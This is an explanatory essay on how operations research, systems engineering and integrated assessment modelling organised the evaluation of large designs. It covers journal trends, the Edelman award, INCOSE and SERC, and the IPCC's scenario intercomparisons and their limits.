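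Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp (2003), in *Drift or Shift?*, tested whether such a drift had happened. They randomly sampled 100 articles from each of three five-year periods across six major journals, three North American and three European. For each article, they recorded whether the setting and data were real, whether the problem and method were new, whether the results were general, and whether the authors suggested further research. An article without real data from an organisation counted as science. One with real data counted as consulting if it applied a standard method to a familiar problem for one client, and as engineering if it did something new and had wider implications. The two coders agreed 77% of the time on a test sample of 30 articles.

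| Where the first author worked | Period | Science | Engineering | Consulting | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1958–1962 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 73 |
| | 1978–1982 | 68% | 26% | 5% | 73 |
| | 1996–2000 | 70% | 23% | 8% | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 1958–1962 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 15 |
| | 1978–1982 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 12 |
| | 1996–2000 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 12 |
| Other countries | 1958–1962 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 12 |
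| | 1978–1982 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 15 |
| | 1996–2000 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 35 |

In North America, science already dominated by about 1960, and its share did not change significantly over the next forty years. Denizel and colleagues concluded that the field there had shifted early and abruptly. Over all three periods, science made up 31% of British authors' articles, compared with 72% of North American authors' articles.

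The difference is probably partly due to who ran the field. In Britain, practitioners led the professional society and took many of the first university posts. The country also had no American-style business schools until after the mid-1960s. British studies often covered a whole industry or a public service, which made them easier to publish than work for a single company.

The British figures rest on very few articles. The rise in science from 20% (three of 15 articles) to 50% (six of 12) could easily be chance.

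The older journals could have become much more theoretical even though the North American trend is flat, because the later samples include *Interfaces*, which was founded for practical work and did not exist in 1960. *Interfaces* supplied 15 of the articles from 1996–2000. In the most extreme case, where all 15 were applied papers by North Americans, 37 of the other 38 North American articles, or 97%, would have been science.

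Reisman and Kirschnick's comparison of the 1962 and 1992 volumes leaves the same possibility open. Denizel and colleagues report that in both years untested theory took up more than half the space and true applications less than a third. Sodhi and Tang report from the same study that the pages of untested theory "grew dramatically" and those of true applications fell. Both summaries can be correct, because untested theory could have had more than half the space in 1962 and still grown by 1992. The turn to theory clearly came early, but it may also have continued in the flagship journals.

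These categories don't record whether a study evaluated a whole design. A paper about one warehouse, for example, counts as engineering if the method is new enough. The figures therefore show how much space the journals gave to work on real problems, which is an upper limit on the space they gave to whole designs.

### Were the professors to blame?

Russell Ackoff, one of the field's American pioneers, blamed academic OR for scattering analysts through their organisations, displacing them and ending the field's interdisciplinary character. He made this case in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), having first presented it at a British conference in 1977. According to *Reassessing the Scope of OR Practice* (Ranyard, Fildes and Hu, 2014), he argued that mathematics in the journals and the misuse of techniques by some practitioners had confined the field to relatively unimportant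 problems, and that it had lost the tangled ones organisations face when they plan strategy.

In a passage reproduced in *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003), Ackoff blamed the decline mainly on universities and the professional societies. He added that he shared the blame because he had helped to start both. In 1962 he had himself called for students and faculty to devote themselves exclusively to research, because otherwise OR would lose its place in science and become "a mere tool" for managers.

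The authorship figures only partly support him. Around 1960, people outside universities wrote 42.5% of the North American articles in Denizel and colleagues' sample, and 77% of their articles were science. The proportion for academics was about the same, so American practitioners were publishing theory too. In Britain, about 16% of practitioners' articles were science. Perhaps American companies kept their useful applications secret and let their staff publish the mathematics, in which case the journals gave a poor picture of practitioners' work. The figures support him better by the late 1990s, when academics outnumbered other North American authors by more than six to one and 74% of their articles were science, compared with 43% of the others'.

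Many British practitioners thought Ackoff's complaint was out of date, because their groups had already become more attentive to clients and less concerned with mathematical formulation. The complaint had little influence in the United States. Ackoff stopped writing for American OR journals in the late 1970s, apart from a farewell in 1987. An INFORMS obituary (2009) quotes the farewell's opening, in which he said of the field, "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me".

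The historian William Thomas credits mathematical techniques with keeping the profession alive, and he also argues that theory helped people evaluate designs. In OR/MS Today, he gives the example of wartime engineers choosing guns for an aircraft. They had only a vague sense of how to trade calibre, rate of fire and accuracy against weight. Analysts put these features into a model of the chance of winning a fight, and people could then argue about the choice in concrete terms. If someone pointed out that the model ignored the opponent's response, a theorist could add it. Thomas thinks that even quite abstract models helped by making people say what they meant by the best solution.

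His example concerns a part of a system and a fairly clear aim. Such theory is less help when people disagree about the aim, as RAND's analysts found. From the 1960s, some researchers, mainly in Britain, developed "problem structuring methods" for these cases, in which an analyst helps people with conflicting goals agree on what the problem is before anyone tries to calculate an answer. Ranyard and colleagues searched for these methods in journals from 2010 to 2014. They found 58 articles among 4,296 in three journals based outside the United States, and none among more than 1,000 in the leading American journals. Keyword searches miss some relevant work, but the lack of any matches in the American journals suggests that American academics had little to gain by studying how to choose a criterion with a client.

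### Journals for practical work

*The Fifth Column Returns* (Camm and Ryan, 2026) describes how the field's leaders noticed the problem early and kept founding journals to solve it. Churchman, the first editor of *Management Science*, wanted mathematicians, managers and philosophers to write for it, but later complained that broad pieces and case studies were hard to publish. In 1960 he helped start *Management Technology* to publish reports of applications and the difficulties of carrying them out. *Management Science* absorbed it four years later. In November 1970 The Institute of Management Sciences announced another journal, *Interfaces*, which the institute's president promised would be brisk and even entertaining.

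*Interfaces* lasted, and its second editor, Gene Woolsey, insisted on real applications with verifiable results. When authors wrote that a client "felt better", he suggested they try a psychology journal. *Operations Research* added its own practice section in 1984.

These changes gave practical work an outlet, but did not give it the same standing as theory. *Interfaces*, now called the *INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics*, published the most reviewed articles in the 1980s and fewer in every decade since. In *INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics Editor's Statement*, its editor, Gorman (2020), reported that the journal received 1.1% of all submissions to INFORMS journals in 2020. He described the society's output as roughly 99% theory and 1% practice, which exaggerates slightly because the other journals occasionally publish applied papers. Total submissions had grown by about half in eight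 years, but submissions to his journal had not kept up.

Gorman gave several reasons. Real problems do not fit the standard models, and an author can rarely prove that a project worked, because nobody can hold the rest of the organisation constant. Managers want results before an academic project can deliver them. Doctoral programmes don't teach applied research. Universities judge papers largely by citations, which favours work that other researchers can build on over work that a company has used. Authors then avoid journals with few citations, which keeps those journals' citations low.

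He suggested that academics publish twice from the same project, with the theory in one journal and the application in his. This could help a theorist who already has a client, but not someone whose contribution is to judge a complete design with existing methods, because that person has no theory paper to publish.

The journals' editors are also mostly academics. Sodhi and Tang found almost no practitioners on the editorial boards of the leading research journals in 2008, and only two among the 26 editors of *Interfaces*. They cite a 1999 survey in which fewer than a quarter of INFORMS's practitioner members considered the two flagship journals relevant to them.

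Gorman (2026) returned to the subject in April with *Bridging the Academic-Practice Gap in Operations Research and Management Science*. He now argued that better communication would not close the gap, because universities do not measure success by the value researchers could deliver to organisations. He wanted faculty to work with organisations over long periods, doctoral programmes to train people for both academia and practice, and universities to reward research for more than its citations. He cites Ackoff (1979) and Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993). The diagnosis has changed little since those papers, perhaps because a professional society can start a journal by itself but universities decide on promotions.

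### A prize for work that someone used

The society also gives the Franz Edelman Award, which dates from 1972. INFORMS's *2018 Franz Edelman Award* sets out rules quite unlike those of a research journal. A client must have put the work into use, and it must have brought significant benefits that the judges can verify. Innovation, difficulty and usefulness elsewhere also count, but a finalist need not be strong in all three. Applying an old method to a new problem can count as innovation.

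Teams enter INFORMS's Edelman Award by submitting a summary of at most 1,500 words. Committee members then check the semi-finalists' work, talk to the client's executives and discuss how the team calculated the benefits, according to INFORMS's *Edelman Award* page. INFORMS's *Franz Edelman Award* timetable allowed about four weeks for this in the 2025 competition. Each finalist team works with coaches and writes a paper of 15 to 25 pages for the practice journal. It then presents the project to the judges for 40 minutes and answers questions for ten. The first prize is $10,000, according to INFORMS's *Franz Edelman Award for Achievement in Advanced Analytics, Operations Research* page, so the main reward is recognition.

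INFORMS (2026) puts the total benefits from all Edelman finalists' projects at more than $446 billion. Gorman, Nittala and Alden (2020), in *Anatomy of the Edelman*, calculated an earlier total of $292 billion by adding each project's achieved savings to at most two years of expected savings and adjusting for inflation. The average was $1.1 billion per project, but the median was only $200 million, so a few very large projects account for much of the total.

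These are the benefits teams claimed when they competed, and Gorman and colleagues did not check what happened afterwards. They cite an earlier study of 42 finalists from private companies between 1989 and 1998, which found that about 60% were still bringing value to the organisation. A project can end for good reasons, such as a merger or a better replacement. Still, some of the savings in the grand total were forecasts, which matters when the total is used as evidence for the field. The total also covers only projects that reached the final, so it does not show the average return on operations research.

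The finalist with the highest reported savings won in only 11 of 46 years, so the judges do not choose on savings alone. Projects worth over $1 billion won 24% of the time, compared with 12% for those worth less than $100 million. The judges do not publish their deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell what decided the other years.

The Edelman prize is the clearest example of OR rewarding usefulness over novelty. Universities were the main outside partner for more than half of the finalists that had one. But it is hard to build a career on a team prize. Finalists' papers averaged 8.4 authors in the ten most recent years that Gorman and colleagues studied, up from 1.8 in the first ten years of papers.

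The rules also suit some kinds of evaluation better than others. An analyst who helps an airline save fuel can point to the savings, but one who finds that a proposed air defence would fail has a weaker entry, because the client must accept the advice and then show what it gained by not building the defence. If the client rejects the advice, the work isn't eligible, however sound it was.

### Standards, handbooks and certificates

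Systems engineers had less reason to care about journals, because most of them worked for companies and government agencies. Their professional body, INCOSE, began in 1990 as an American council and became international in 1995. It publishes a research journal, *Systems Engineering*, but many of its members' joint projects produce documents for working engineers, such as a handbook on how to carry out the processes in the international standard for systems engineering.

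A handbook rewards practical advice that a research journal would probably reject. For example, an engineer may have learned how to write requirements that two suppliers will interpret in the same way. This is not a new discovery in the academic sense, but a handbook gets the advice to people who can use it, and later editions can correct it.

INCOSE also certifies individuals, so an engineer can earn credentials for integrating and checking other people's designs without publishing a paper. A beginner can qualify as an associate by passing an examination based on the handbook. The next level also requires at least five years of experience and references. For the highest level, INCOSE assesses a senior engineer's long record of leadership and achievement instead of setting an examination.

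An examination can test whether candidates know the recommended process, but not whether they would notice that a customer has asked for the wrong system. References and experience are better evidence of judgement, but a referee may not know how the candidate's projects performed years later. The aerospace assessments faced a harder test, because NASA eventually finds out what a mission costs.

Standards also carry the risk that a company will give little thought to the documents a contract requires and produce them only to satisfy the contract. A system built on standards and certificates could reward complete paperwork for a poor design, much as OR's journals could reward elegant mathematics that nobody used.

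### University research with a Pentagon sponsor

Systems engineering also has academic researchers, and since 2008 the US Defense Department has paid many of them through the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC). SERC is a university-affiliated research center run by Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. Such a center has a long-term government sponsor, like an FFRDC, but belongs to a university. SERC (2023) describes it as the first such center organised as a network. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens Professor Dinesh Verma Receives 2025 INCOSE Pioneer Award* puts the number of universities in the network at 26.

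INCOSE gave Verma the award for establishing and sustaining a research organisation. The choice fits a profession that values getting a large group of people to work together. An operations researcher would be more likely to win academic honours for a theorem.

The sponsor can influence what SERC studies in several ways. *Systems Engineering Research Needs and Workforce Development Assessment* (Verma, Collopy and Pallas, 2018) explains that core funding pays for a technical plan, which draws on advice from a government board and SERC's own research council. Individual defence organisations can pay for their own tasks. Researchers can also propose ideas and receive a small grant to develop them, and may get much more money later.

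For the 2018 assessment, researchers visited or telephoned government laboratories, military engineering centres and other organisations, and surveyed INCOSE's fellows. They drew 139 research objectives from the replies. Many organisations wanted better ways to check models and systems. One naval centre asked how to verify a model with very little data, and JPL asked how to check systems that learn. SERC's researchers get such questions directly from people who need the answers, whereas OR's theorists often had to guess which results would be useful.

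SERC (2012) reported that by the end of its fourth year the network had received more than $25 million in awards, and more than 350 researchers and students had worked on its projects. It said the network measured success by "demonstrable effect, not just publications and tools", but it gave more conventional examples of progress, including over $4 million in further funding for existing projects and their offshoots, more than 20 published papers, and university courses that used the research. Further funding is some evidence that a sponsor found the work useful, but none of these examples shows that a weapon system turned out better.

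One of SERC's larger projects produced the first full version of the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK) in 2012. The SEBoK synthesises existing knowledge, and a researcher might struggle to win an ordinary science grant for that kind of work. SERC could pay for it because its sponsor employs thousands of people who need to look things up.

SERC also tries to create careers that span universities and employers. Under a fellowship programme begun in 2012, companies and laboratories choose employees to study for a doctorate and let them spend a fifth of their working time on it. Boeing and MITRE were the first to join. These students keep their jobs, so they depend less on the academic job market than a doctoral student in OR would.

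The network risks becoming insular. Its universities supplied 38% of the accepted papers and half of the session chairs at the field's 2012 research conference. This was a sign of influence, as SERC said, but it also means that people with the same main sponsor were often reviewing one another's work and presenting to one another.

### MIT's experiment

In 1998 MIT created the Engineering Systems Division to study large systems, such as transport, energy supply and manufacturing, as wholes. It combined engineering with management and social science. Most of its professors also held appointments in a traditional department. This kept them in touch with their original disciplines, but young professors had to satisfy colleagues in a field that might not value interdisciplinary work.

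In 2015, after the division had lasted only 17 years under its own name, MIT absorbed it into a new Institute for Data, Systems, and Society. The institute kept the interest in large social and technical systems and gave a central place to statistics and data. This may have been a promotion for the subject, which gained better methods and a wider base. It may also have repeated what happened to OR, where techniques with a clear academic identity became more prominent than the problems they were meant to solve. The reorganisation alone is not enough to tell which reading is right.

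### Does systems engineering improve projects?

Employers who pay for certificates and handbooks presumably think that systems engineering helps. The best-known evidence is a survey by Joseph Elm and Dennis Goldenson of Carnegie Mellon University, *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (2012). Respondents, mostly defence contractors, reported what systems engineering each of 148 projects had done, how difficult the project was, and how well it had met its budget, schedule and technical requirements.

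Elm and Goldenson divided the projects into three groups by how much systems engineering they did. Of the projects that did the least, 15% reached the highest of three performance levels, compared with 57% of those that did the most. The gap was wider among difficult projects, where the figures were 8% and 62%. One would expect this wider gap if systems engineering works, because the parts of a difficult project can conflict in more ways.

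The survey cannot show that systems engineering caused the difference, because well-run companies may do more of it and also finish more projects on time for other reasons. Suppose well-run companies succeed 70% of the time and badly run ones 5%, however much systems engineering they do. If well-run companies made up 80% of the group that did the most systems engineering and 15% of the group that did the least, the success rates would be 57% and about 15%, which matches the survey. The two groups would have to differ a great deal for this to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

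The answers may also be biased. The organisers found respondents through professional societies that promote systems engineering, and companies chose whether to reply. The same person usually described both the work and the results, so someone proud of a successful project might remember the planning as more thorough than it was.

Eric Honour's doctoral thesis, *Systems Engineering Return on Investment* (2013), tried to measure the effect in dollars. He interviewed project leaders about their projects' spending and results, and estimated that a typical project does best when it spends about 14% of its total cost on systems engineering. A project that did almost no systems engineering could save about $7 for each extra dollar it spent there, while one that already spent the usual amount could save $3.50. The falling return is plausible, since the first checks should catch the worst mistakes.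 But Honour's estimates also come from comparing different projects, so they have the same problem with well-run companies.

A better test would assign extra systems engineering to some projects at random. Few sponsors would agree to this for a warship, but they might for many small projects of the same kind. Student teams would be easier to organise, and one SERC programme had more than 360 students at 14 institutions working on design projects. However, results from students might not apply to a contractor with thousands of staff.

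Both studies also measure a project's success mainly by whether it delivered what the contract specified, on time and within budget. Paxson's cheap bombers might have met that standard even though there were too few atomic bombs for them to carry.

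## How did integrated assessment modelling become a community without a shared theory?

Integrated assessment modellers started without the common mathematics that operations researchers have or the standards and handbooks that systems engineers have. They also had no single theory of how to join energy, the economy, land and climate in one model, whereas climate physicists can all begin from the same laws of physics. For *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action*, Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï interviewed 15 modellers and other experts, whose backgrounds included aircraft engineering, biology, economics and operations research.

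Their models are just as varied. IMAGE, a Dutch model, grew out of environmental simulation. One of its modellers preferred to describe farming in cows and tonnes of cereal instead of euros, because it is the cows that affect the environment. REMIND, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, began as an economic model of technological innovation. The Italian model WITCH descends from one by the economist William Nordhaus and adds game theory.

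These choices affect the results. Nappo explains in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that some models assume decision-makers foresee the long-term consequences of everything they do, while others assume they revise their strategy at regular intervals. Cutting emissions tends to cost more in the second kind of model, especially if it also assumes imperfect markets. A government that asks ten teams what a climate target would cost may therefore get ten estimates based on slightly different assumptions. The modellers became a community largely by organising ways to compare such estimates.

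### Two meeting places

Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum has run comparisons of energy models since the 1970s and of climate policy models since the 1990s. It brings teams together to study a common question but does not directly pay for their research, so they need other funding. Teams join partly for recognition. One team leader told Cointe and colleagues that taking part was "a matter of pedigree", because it showed that other modellers took the team's model seriously.

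Scientific organisations from twelve countries, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna in 1972 so that researchers from East and West could work together. Its name refers to the systems analysis that RAND had developed for the US Air Force. IIASA's members are national scientific bodies, such as academies, whose annual dues gave it an income that did not depend on any one project. That income did depend on members staying, and the US government later withdrew its support.

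Researchers at IIASA began modelling energy systems in the 1970s, and many modellers from other countries spent time there. In the 1990s energy research and climate research began to merge, and Nebojsa Nakicenovic of IIASA became one of the new field's leading figures.

### The IPCC hands over its scenarios

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which some people now propose as a model for assessing AI, was established in 1988. It assesses published research for governments and does no research of its own. But climate modellers needed emissions projections to project warming, so for its first reports the IPCC organised the production of emissions scenarios itself.

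The scenarios for the IPCC's first report, in 1990, came from just two models. For the third generation of scenarios, published in 2000, a 50-author team used six models to produce 40 scenarios, according to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC. This was the first opportunity for many modelling teams to work together.

As the scenarios became more influential, they attracted more criticism. At an IPCC workshop in 2005, participants objected that the panel would have "a potential conflict of interest" if it both created and assessed scenarios. In 2006 the IPCC handed the job of creating scenarios to the research community and described itself as a "catalyst".

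Accounts of how the modellers' association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), was founded differ slightly. On its website, the IAMC describes its creation in 2007 as a response to a call from the IPCC. The modellers whom Cointe and colleagues interviewed recalled lobbying for the work. One said they had spent four workshops persuading the IPCC's leaders, until its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, pointed out that they had no funding or support. A few of them then "got together overnight" and decided to start an institution. The founders were Nakicenovic, John Weyant of the Energy Modeling Forum, and Mikiko Kainuma of Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies.

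Both versions may be true, since an organisation can lobby for an invitation that it later accepts. Either way, the handover did little to separate the people who made scenarios from those who assessed them. Two of the three founders had worked on the IPCC's 2000 scenarios, and many of the consortium's participants became lead authors of the next IPCC report.

The consortium's first task was to organise four emissions pathways for climate modellers. Under the old procedure, one group wrote stories about future societies, modellers calculated the emissions, climate modellers calculated the warming, and others could study the damage only after that. This time, the researchers first chose four published pathways that led to different amounts of warming, so climate modellers could start immediately while other teams worked out what kinds of society and policy might produce each amount.

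Researchers later wrote five standard storylines, which range from a cooperative, sustainable world to one of regional conflict. The current framework is a grid of these storylines against levels of warming. Two teams with quite different theories can try to model the same combination of storyline and warming level.

The consortium was meant only for this job, but other modellers kept coming to its annual meetings. One participant recalled, "I didn't know why they were coming", because the meetings were all about the four pathways. The organisers turned the consortium into something closer to a professional society, with an open conference and working groups on subjects such as data and model evaluation. It still had no permanent funds. The founders' institutions had supported it until 2009, and it continued to rely on its member organisations, so its work was mostly limited to meetings and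 communication.

### How a model intercomparison works

The research itself takes place largely in model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run the same scenarios through different models. Suppose the question is how much it would cost to limit warming to 2°C if some technologies were unavailable. The coordinators draw up a grid like this one:

| Climate policy | All technologies | No carbon capture | No new nuclear power | Slower gains in efficiency |
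|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Current pledges | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 2°C limit | Required | Required | Required | Optional |

The example has 12 scenarios, and real projects typically have 10 to 20. If 15 teams take part, they will produce at least 75 results and perhaps as many as 180.

The teams first run a diagnostic test. Each puts the same series of carbon prices into its model, and the coordinators compare how quickly emissions fall. If a price of $100 a tonne cuts emissions by 20% in model A and 50% in model B, then B will probably give a lower cost than A for any climate target. The test does not show which model is more realistic, but it helps the teams interpret the later results.

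The teams then agree on some common inputs, such as population growth, and run the scenarios. They upload the results to a shared database, usually on IIASA's servers, in a standard format that makes errors easier to spot. Suppose removing carbon capture raises the cost of meeting the 2°C limit by 40% in model A and by 150% in model B. Nothing else changed in either model, so the missing technology explains each increase. The gap between the two increases comes from differences between the models, which the teams can then investigate.

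The leaders of each part of the project analyse the results with the other teams and publish papers, often together in a special issue of a journal. When the IPCC's authors call for scenarios, the teams submit theirs to a larger database. The authors check them, group them by projected warming, and use them in the next report.

One modeller told Cointe and colleagues that, fifteen years earlier, a team would run three or four scenarios and send them in a spreadsheet, and someone would make the slides by hand. By the time of the interview, each team might submit 20 scenarios, which researchers analysed with shared programs.

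Comparison becomes harder when a model cannot meet a target. Suppose three models put the cost of a 2°C limit at 1%, 2% and 6% of world income, an average of 3%. For a 1.5°C limit, the first two give 2% and 4%, and the third finds no solution. The average is still 3%, even though the cost doubled in both models that could meet the stricter limit. Nappo notes that scenarios reaching the most ambitious targets tend to have unusually optimistic assumptions. Analysts can avoid misleading averages like the one in this example by comparing only models that reached both targets and by reporting the failures.

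### Who supplied the fifth report's scenarios?

For its fifth report, in 2014, the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions collected 1,184 scenarios from 30 models. Eleven of the models supplied 966 of them, or 82%. About 95% came from intercomparison projects:

| Project | Led by | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| AMPERE | Potsdam Institute | 378 |
| EMF27 | Energy Modeling Forum | 362 |
| ROSE | Potsdam Institute | 105 |
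| LIMITS | FEEM, an Italian research foundation | 84 |
| AME | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, US | 83 |
| EMF22 | Energy Modeling Forum | 70 |
| Four smaller projects | Various | 38 |
| Other sources | Various | 64 |

AMPERE and EMF27 together supplied 740 scenarios, or 63% of the collection, so the questions that the two projects' organisers chose for their grids determined most of what it contained. A project with a large grid also counts for more in any average than one with a small grid, even if the small grid was designed to answer a better question.

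The concentration had some advantages. When 14 models run the same grid, as in AMPERE, readers can see how much an answer depends on the choice of model. A collection of 1,184 unrelated studies would have given the IPCC more variety but much less chance of finding out why their results differed.

### Money, deadlines and standing

The European Union paid for AMPERE, LIMITS and several smaller projects through its research programmes. These grants became one of the main sources of income for modelling teams, and the largest for European ones. They also brought together groups that had worked separately. The EU wanted advice on its target of limiting warming to 2°C, so many of the projects assessed whether the world could meet that target and what it would cost.

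Research that supports a sponsor's policy can still open new scientific questions. Cointe and colleagues cite an earlier study of ADAM, another EU-funded project, which found that the work did so even though the modellers aligned it with the European Commission's goals and did not challenge them.

The IPCC did not pay the modelling teams, but its reports gave them deadlines. For the sixth report, a scenario had to appear in an eligible report or a paper accepted by a journal, in either case by 11 October 2021 (IAMC and IIASA, 2022). During the busiest years of scenario work after 2005, some modellers met almost every other month, at IPCC expert meetings or through EU projects.

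The IPCC's reports also gave modellers standing. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) analysed all 33,585 references in the six reports on cutting emissions. On average, integrated assessment research supplied about 10% of the references, although it made up only 1% to 5% of the research on cutting emissions. The chapters that relied on it most made up 14% of the third to sixth reports but received 29% of the citations in the summaries for policymakers. The 10% is probably too high, because Gusheva and colleagues counted everything by any researcher who had written at least one cited paper using these models.

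Twenty-one people wrote or co-wrote more than half of this research in the fifth report, and 76% of them were also authors of the report. Most modellers in the study were men, and the largest numbers worked in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands.

Modellers who helped write the reports may have favoured work they knew. But in the sixth report, the proportion of leading modellers who helped write it rose to 83%, while the modellers' share of the references fell, so authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Gusheva and colleagues also suggest that no other field had combined its research so systematically in a form that policymakers could use.

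This gave modellers a kind of credit that operations researchers who applied standard methods often lacked. Modellers who ran a standard grid did not need to invent a new method to co-author a paper, contribute to a public database and see the IPCC use their results.

Some modellers complained that repeated comparisons left them too little time to improve their models or explore what was distinctive about them. Shared protocols and data formats also encouraged modellers to give their models similar features. One modeller described the result as "group thinking", and outside critics found the community insular. But modellers also understood one another's work better and argued less heatedly about basic approaches.

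### The sixth and seventh reports

For the IPCC's sixth report on cutting emissions, published in 2022, the consortium and IIASA issued the call for scenarios under an agreement with the working group's leaders. IAMC and IIASA's *Request for Emissions Scenario Data* (2020) sets out the terms. The database grew to 3,131 scenarios, including regional, national and sectoral ones (IAMC, *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database*, presented by Edward Byers, IIASA). IIASA says comparison projects again supplied most of them.

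Teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed the checks. To pass, a scenario had to cover certain basic quantities, and its figures for recent emissions and energy production had to be close to the historical record. These checks can catch a model whose starting figures are wrong, but they are a weak test of its projections for 2080. The IPCC also filled in emissions of gases that scenarios had left out, and used simplified climate models to estimate how much warming each scenario would cause.

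The modellers' influence on the rest of the report declined. Their research made up more than 10% of the references in over 60% of the fifth report's chapters, but in only 20% of the sixth's. Gusheva and colleagues think the most likely reason is that other research on cutting emissions grew faster.

At an IPCC workshop in Bangkok in April 2023, 94 experts from 47 countries discussed, among other things, how to involve a wider range of people in making scenarios (IPCC 2023). The consortium has since organised studies of national scenarios, partly because global models often represent individual countries poorly. By July 2026, more than 130 teams had expressed interest in its second study and 96 had registered (IAMC 2026).

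IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* describes an open community database to which modellers can submit scenarios for the IPCC's seventh report. Both the report's authors and other researchers can use the data. The report's authors could consider scenarios submitted by 29 September 2026 for their first draft and will consider later ones for the second draft in 2027. In *Contribution to IPCC AR7*, the Scenario Compass Initiative asks particularly for scenarios that explore equity and justice or that do not simply extend current social and economic trends.

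### Is agreement among models evidence?

In the sixth report's database, every scenario with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C had global emissions peaking by 2025, and the IPCC reported this as a main finding. Nappo partly defends the reasoning. Many teams, using models that were not all alike, had looked for realistic ways to meet the target, including ways that delayed action. If none of them found one with a later peak, that is some evidence that a later peak would not work.

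The argument depends on how independent the teams were. Modellers borrow components and assumptions from one another, and one team may submit dozens of variations on a single scenario. In statistics, if *n* estimates are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 100 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Even this calculation is too generous to the scenarios, because it treats them as random draws from the range of possible futures. Nappo argues that they are nothing of the kind, so nobody should read the middle scenario as the most likely future, or the share of scenarios with some feature as its probability.

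In 2023, Mark Dekker of PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, and colleagues published an analysis of why the sixth report's scenarios differ. They divided the variation in each quantity among three causes: the climate target, the model, and all other assumptions. In a small example, two models each project solar power and coal use in 2050, in arbitrary units, under a weak and a strict target.

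| | Model A, weak target | Model A, strict target | Model B, weak target | Model B, strict target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Coal use | 100 | 20 | 90 | 10 |

Solar power averages 20 under the weak target and 30 under the strict one. The averages for the two models are further apart, at 15 and 35. The variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) is 125, of which the choice of model accounts for 100, or 80%, and the target for 25, or 20%. For coal, the target accounts for about 98% of the variance. Both models project more solar power under the strict target, but a government deciding how much to build would get very different figures from the two models.

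Two models supplied 49% of the scenarios in the real database. To correct for this, Dekker and colleagues repeatedly drew equal numbers of scenarios for each combination of model and target. They found that the target explained most of the variation in total emissions and in most uses of fossil fuels. It was also the main influence on total renewable electricity until about 2050. The model mattered more for most individual technologies, including solar power after 2030 and hydrogen in transport. One model's typical figure for biofuel in transport in 2050 was 4 to 40 times those of the other models.

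Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because a scenario almost by definition needs low emissions to meet a strict climate target. Agreement that coal without carbon capture almost disappears is more informative, because the emissions cuts could have come from elsewhere. Disagreement can be informative too. If one model meets a target mainly with solar power and another mainly with nuclear power, both plans may be possible, and governments may have a choice.

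The third cause, other assumptions, explained little of the variation in most quantities. Most of the scenarios made similar assumptions about population, economic growth and international conflict, so this result does not show that those factors matter little. Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green (2024) broke down the variation in a similar way in *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model*. Nappo reports that they could separate the effects of the storylines more clearly because they used a set of scenarios designed for comparison. They concluded that advice on carbon capture for fossil fuels and on hydrogen was the least reliable.

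These results are a good reason not to rely on one team. PBL's *The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes* warns that reports for policymakers still often rely on one.

### What the database left out

About 90% of the scenarios in the sixth report used the "middle-of-the-road" storyline, in which current trends broadly continue. In half of the scenarios, the world's population in 2100 fell within a narrow range around nine billion, while the United Nations' central projection in 2019 was nearly eleven billion. Nappo suggests that modellers thought the middle storyline the most plausible, and that ambitious targets were easier to reach in their models under this storyline than in a world of conflict or heavy fossil fuel use.

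Nappo thinks the IPCC's main conclusions hold despite this bias, because even the middle storyline, without climate policies, leads to far more warming than governments have agreed to allow. But a finance minister may need to know which investments would still make sense if international cooperation broke down. A plan that depends on expensive technology and foreign partners could be the cheapest in the middle storyline but fail in a divided world, and adding more scenarios with the middle storyline would not reveal that risk.

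Global models can also miss what matters in a particular country. Nappo describes a study of biofuel in Brazil, where sugarcane farms, mills and distilleries already support a large industry. The global models took little account of this and produced much the same recommendations for Brazil as for other regions. A detailed regional model represented the industry better but missed savings that depended on what the rest of the world was doing, so neither kind of model was adequate alone.

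One response is to give scenarios different weights. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, proposed the formula

weight = relevance × quality / similarity to other scenarios.

Suppose three nearly identical scenarios reach net-zero emissions in 2090 and a quite different one does so in 2060. The simple average is 2082.5. If each of the three similar scenarios gets a third of the weight of the different one, the average becomes 2075.

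Beath and colleagues applied the method to the sixth report's 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Allowing for similarity between scenarios moved the median date for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century, so the median falls among the last of those 50, where a small change in the weights can move it a long way. Among the 50 alone, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068. The dates for net-zero carbon dioxide hardly changed.

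Weighting reduces the influence of repetition, but it cannot add futures that nobody has modelled. Two proposals that Nappo compares would change how the IPCC collects scenarios. One, from Glen Peters and colleagues, would create a body to oversee a planned set of intercomparisons, which could require teams to cover neglected storylines and regions. This would bring back the problem that led the IPCC to stop making scenarios, because critics could accuse the body of choosing questions that favoured certain policies.

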